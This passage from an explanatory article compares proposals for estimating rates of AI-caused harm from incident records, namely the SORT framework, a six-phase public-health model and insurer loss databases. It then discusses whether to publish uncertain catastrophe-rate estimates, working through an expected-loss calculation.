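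### Proposals for better measurement

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question. In their framework, SORT, the question has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. One such question is how many of the conversations in which US users seek support about self-harm end with a chatbot encouraging it in a given year. The opportunity for harm is the exposure, so anyone using the framework has to state the denominator of the rate.

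The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, similar to the margins of error above. The result is one of four trends rather than a rate. For example, the trend is "escalating" if harm per use rises and exposure isn't falling, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use doesn't. The chatbot study's result was "mitigating", but the simulation gave a 32% chance that the trend was unclassifiable.

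Being willing to give no answer is a strength. Mengesha and colleagues want the analyst to abstain when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans a factor of more than 100. The range in the worked example spans a factor of 168, so by that standard an analyst with 40 incidents shouldn't publish a catastrophe rate. With 400 incidents, the range would span a factor of 14, which is below the threshold.

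SORT works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable. The categories also don't measure scale, so a problem can be classed as mitigating while it hurts more people every year.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, goes beyond rates. It proposes that expert panels declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached, as health agencies did during COVID-19. The first three are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence and rapid expansion. A harm can then become endemic, with or without effective mitigation, and may finally become rare again. The paper suggests measures for each phase, such as audits or mandatory reporting.

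Their study of deepfakes shows what this can add. They adjusted 296 incidents for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, and found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The finding held under many different settings, but labelling the phase required judgement. Their six-phase rules classified the later period as endemic and mitigated, and they changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk structurally. A policymaker would respond differently to the two labels. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the phase stays at "no evidenced occurrence" until the first one occurs.

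Insurers could supply data on losses in dollars, which the other proposals lack. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with their customers' private ones, and to consider requiring a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. They also suggest that insurers partner with AI developers to track how much each customer uses the systems. These data would cover both severity and exposure. They think governments could help by requiring disclosure of severe incidents and by setting up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, which would be well suited to collecting reports of near misses.

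Most insurance against AI failures currently comes from general policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer may not know which claims belong in the database. The losses are also likely to cluster, because Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If each defect led to 100 claims, a database of 1,000 claims might contain only ten independent events.

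### Whether to publish a rate

Some would say that an analyst shouldn't publish a rate with a margin of error this large. The answer in the worked example depends mostly on the assumed exponent and detection probability, and readers tend to remember the central figure and forget the range. Abraham and colleagues describe how an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog, which called deepfake fraud "a default business model", became a newspaper headline about a "study" four days later. An estimate of one catastrophe every 11 years would be even more likely to make headlines. Abraham and colleagues conclude that current reporting can't support exact estimates of risk, and that expert judgement informed by data is the realistic alternative.

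Many decisions also require only a bound on the rate, not a precise central estimate. Suppose each catastrophe would cost $10 billion. At the bottom of the range in the example, the expected loss is about $70 million a year. A precaution that cost $50 million a year and prevented these catastrophes would be worthwhile anywhere in the range.

The case for publishing is strongest for more expensive precautions. At the central estimate of 0.09 a year, the expected loss is about $0.9 billion, which wouldn't justify spending $1 billion a year. But the range is lopsided, since the true rate could be more than one a year higher than the estimate and can't be even 0.1 lower. If the analyst treats the error as a lognormal probability distribution for the true rate, the average rate is $e^{1.71/2}$, or 2.3, times the central estimate. The expected loss is then about $2.2 billion, and the precaution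 is worth buying. A regulator who saw only the central figure, or only a phase, would miss this. (The average is sensitive to the highest plausible rates, though, and those are the least certain part of the calculation.)

Expert judgement doesn't avoid the problem either. An expert who recommends the $1 billion precaution must think the rate is above about 0.1 a year, whether or not they say so. Writing the calculation down lets others see which assumption affects the result most and replace any they reject. They can also test parts of it. For example, a forecast of next year's recorded deadly incidents can be checked within about a year, allowing for late reports.

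On balance, publishing an estimated rate seems better for harms that already appear in the record, provided that the analyst states the threshold, the full margin of error and the tail model. For catastrophes that have no smaller version, analysts have no data to fit a rate to, so they can offer only an upper bound based on the absence of such events in the record, or an openly subjective judgement.
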